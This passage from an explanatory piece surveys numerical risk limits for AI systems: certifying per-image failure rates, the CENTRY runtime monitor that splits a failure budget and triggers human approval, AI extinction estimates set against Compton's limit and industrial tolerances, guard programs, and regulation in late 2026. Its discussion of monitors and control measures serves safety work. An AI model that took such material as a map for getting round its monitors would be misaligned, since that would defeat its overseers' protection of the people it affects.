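The example also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour. If the car processed ten images a second and one misread image could cause a crash, the limit would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. But a car can often recover when the next image is clear, so the right conversion depends on the whole braking system. The first step also discards images that the network gets wrong from the start, so the certified rate excludes the network's most obvious failures.

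Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system. They exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the specified range, and they require a new test after every material update. The first stage is their better idea. A developer cannot derive δ from the data, so somebody has to choose it, and Levy and Perl want that choice made in public before the system goes into service.

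### Dividing a failure budget

In *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), the limit applies to a system that is already running. Risk here means expected harm, which depends on how many people a failure could affect and how fast it could spread. The operator sets a separate maximum risk for each of the system's training data, hardware and model. A monitoring program estimates the three risks from the system's behaviour and intervenes when one becomes too high, for instance by requiring human approval for certain actions.

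The program also has a failure budget. Let δ be the permitted probability that any of the three risks exceeds its maximum during the next T time steps. In the simplest version, each component gets an equal share for each step:

δ ÷ (3 × T)

If δ is 1 per cent and T is 1,000, the share is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. As with the parts of a shutdown system, the total is an upper bound even when the failures are not independent.

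The division is therefore sound, but the monitor's error in each probability must be no larger than the share itself, about three in a million. To verify a probability that low by observation, an operator would need about 900,000 comparable steps without an excess, and nobody can observe the three risks directly. Banerjee and Raju say that their guarantees hold only if the estimates are accurate and the interventions work, and that operators must establish both for each system.

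The period that the budget covers also matters. If the 1,000 steps cover one day and each new day gets a new budget of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one excess in a year can be as high as 97 per cent when the days are independent. An excess means only that the expected harm is above its maximum, not that an accident has happened. Still, an operator who quotes the 1 per cent without saying that it applies to a single day is being very misleading.

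### Limits for existential catastrophe

The MIRI essay compares AI with the first atomic bomb test. Some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability was higher than three in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

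*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from many industries for the same purpose. The table lists some of these limits alongside figures from the MIRI essay.

| Event | Probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, local failure of an ordinary US building | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Year |
| Sudden, widespread failure of the same building | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Year |
| Harm to the most endangered member of the public in a US rocket launch | 10⁻⁶ | Launch |
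| One death from a single source of risk in a refinery | About 10⁻⁴ | Year |
| Death of a NASA crew | 1 in 270 | Mission |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, Compton's limit | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | One test |
| Extinction from AI, survey median | 5 to 10% | The whole field, no fixed period |

The last row is an estimate of the danger, while the others are limits that somebody was prepared to accept. The units also differ. The essay concedes that the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over a century and 100 projects would be about five in a million per project-year, close to Compton's number. The total would still be 5 per cent, so this wouldn't make the risk acceptable, but it shows that the choice of unit can make the same risk look much smaller.

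Compton's limit isn't especially strict for an event of this size. A three-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 24,000 lives. Extending the limits for chemical plants to eight billion deaths gives a maximum rate of about 10⁻¹² a year from the British figure and about 10⁻²³ from the Dutch line. No argument could establish that an AI system meets such limits, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far greater.

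The essay's author doesn't expect even Compton's limit to be met. By their rough estimate, a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might make extinction 10 to 100 times less likely, and a massive investment in safety research might make it a further 10 times less likely. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, both measures together would still leave it at 17 to 170 times Compton's limit of three in a million.

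The two rows for buildings are the most useful precedent in the table. American engineers permit a sudden and widespread failure about one-fortieth as often as a gradual and local one in the same building. An AI standard could likewise set a lower maximum rate for failures that affect all users at once, or that leave no time to react, without first settling the probability of extinction.

### Objections to setting a number

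Bloomfield and Rushby accept numerical limits in general but doubt that present methods can show that AI meets them. Testers treat a model as a black box, which gives "very low confidence", and no one has personal experience of a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. They say that developers can't reach that rate by applying everyday methods more diligently, so critical systems need different methods from the start.

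One objection to giving a model its own failure rate is that the danger of a wrong answer depends on what the surrounding system does with it, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what that system will be. A wrong dose in a draft that a pharmacist checks is a different failure from the same dose sent straight to a pump. In aviation, the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a particular aeroplane.

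A system can also be certified despite its most serious faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, software-related accidents in modern aircraft came from wrong or missing requirements, and no crash happened because software failed to meet its specification. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Testing against a stated limit does not detect such a mistake, and requirements are much harder to write for an AI system with thousands of uses.

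Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying less on the model. A guard, a simple program that engineers can verify thoroughly, checks each action and blocks those outside a safe range. In the pump example, the guard could refuse any dose above a fixed maximum. This works where checking an action is easier than choosing one. A simple guard against bad legal advice or persuasive lies is much harder to write. They also recommend a second, differently built system as a cross-check, but warn against assuming that the two systems fail independently.

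The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly concludes that engineers must design the rest of the system to cope with frequent perception errors. An error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on a well-known test of image recognition, while safety standards can require failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The report calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per image, the second is usually per hour, and many misread images do no harm. But the two figures differ by a factor of 50 million, so a more careful conversion is unlikely to close the gap.

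Zamalloa-Chion worries that a law requiring a very low probability might encourage "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". This is a real danger when nobody can check the result, as with the chance of extinction. The danger is much smaller for a limit of one failure in 10,000 requests, because an independent tester can repeat the measurement in an afternoon.

### What the rules require in late 2026

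Levy and Perl reviewed the main regulatory frameworks in early 2026 and found none that states an acceptable level of risk as a number. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to manage risks and to show that their systems are accurate and robust. It lets providers decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and legal scholars complain that most providers certify themselves. Providers of general-purpose models have additional duties when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold based on size rather than failures.

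The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the United States, the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. Organisations that use it are meant to define how much risk they will tolerate, but it doesn't include a suggested figure.

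Developers' own frameworks mostly use capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has levels called High and Critical for what a model could do in fields such as cyberattacks, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Each level resembles a severity class without a maximum failure rate, because it reflects how much harm the model could do, not how often the safeguards are allowed to fail. According to the MIRI essay, no major developer was known to have published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards are in place.
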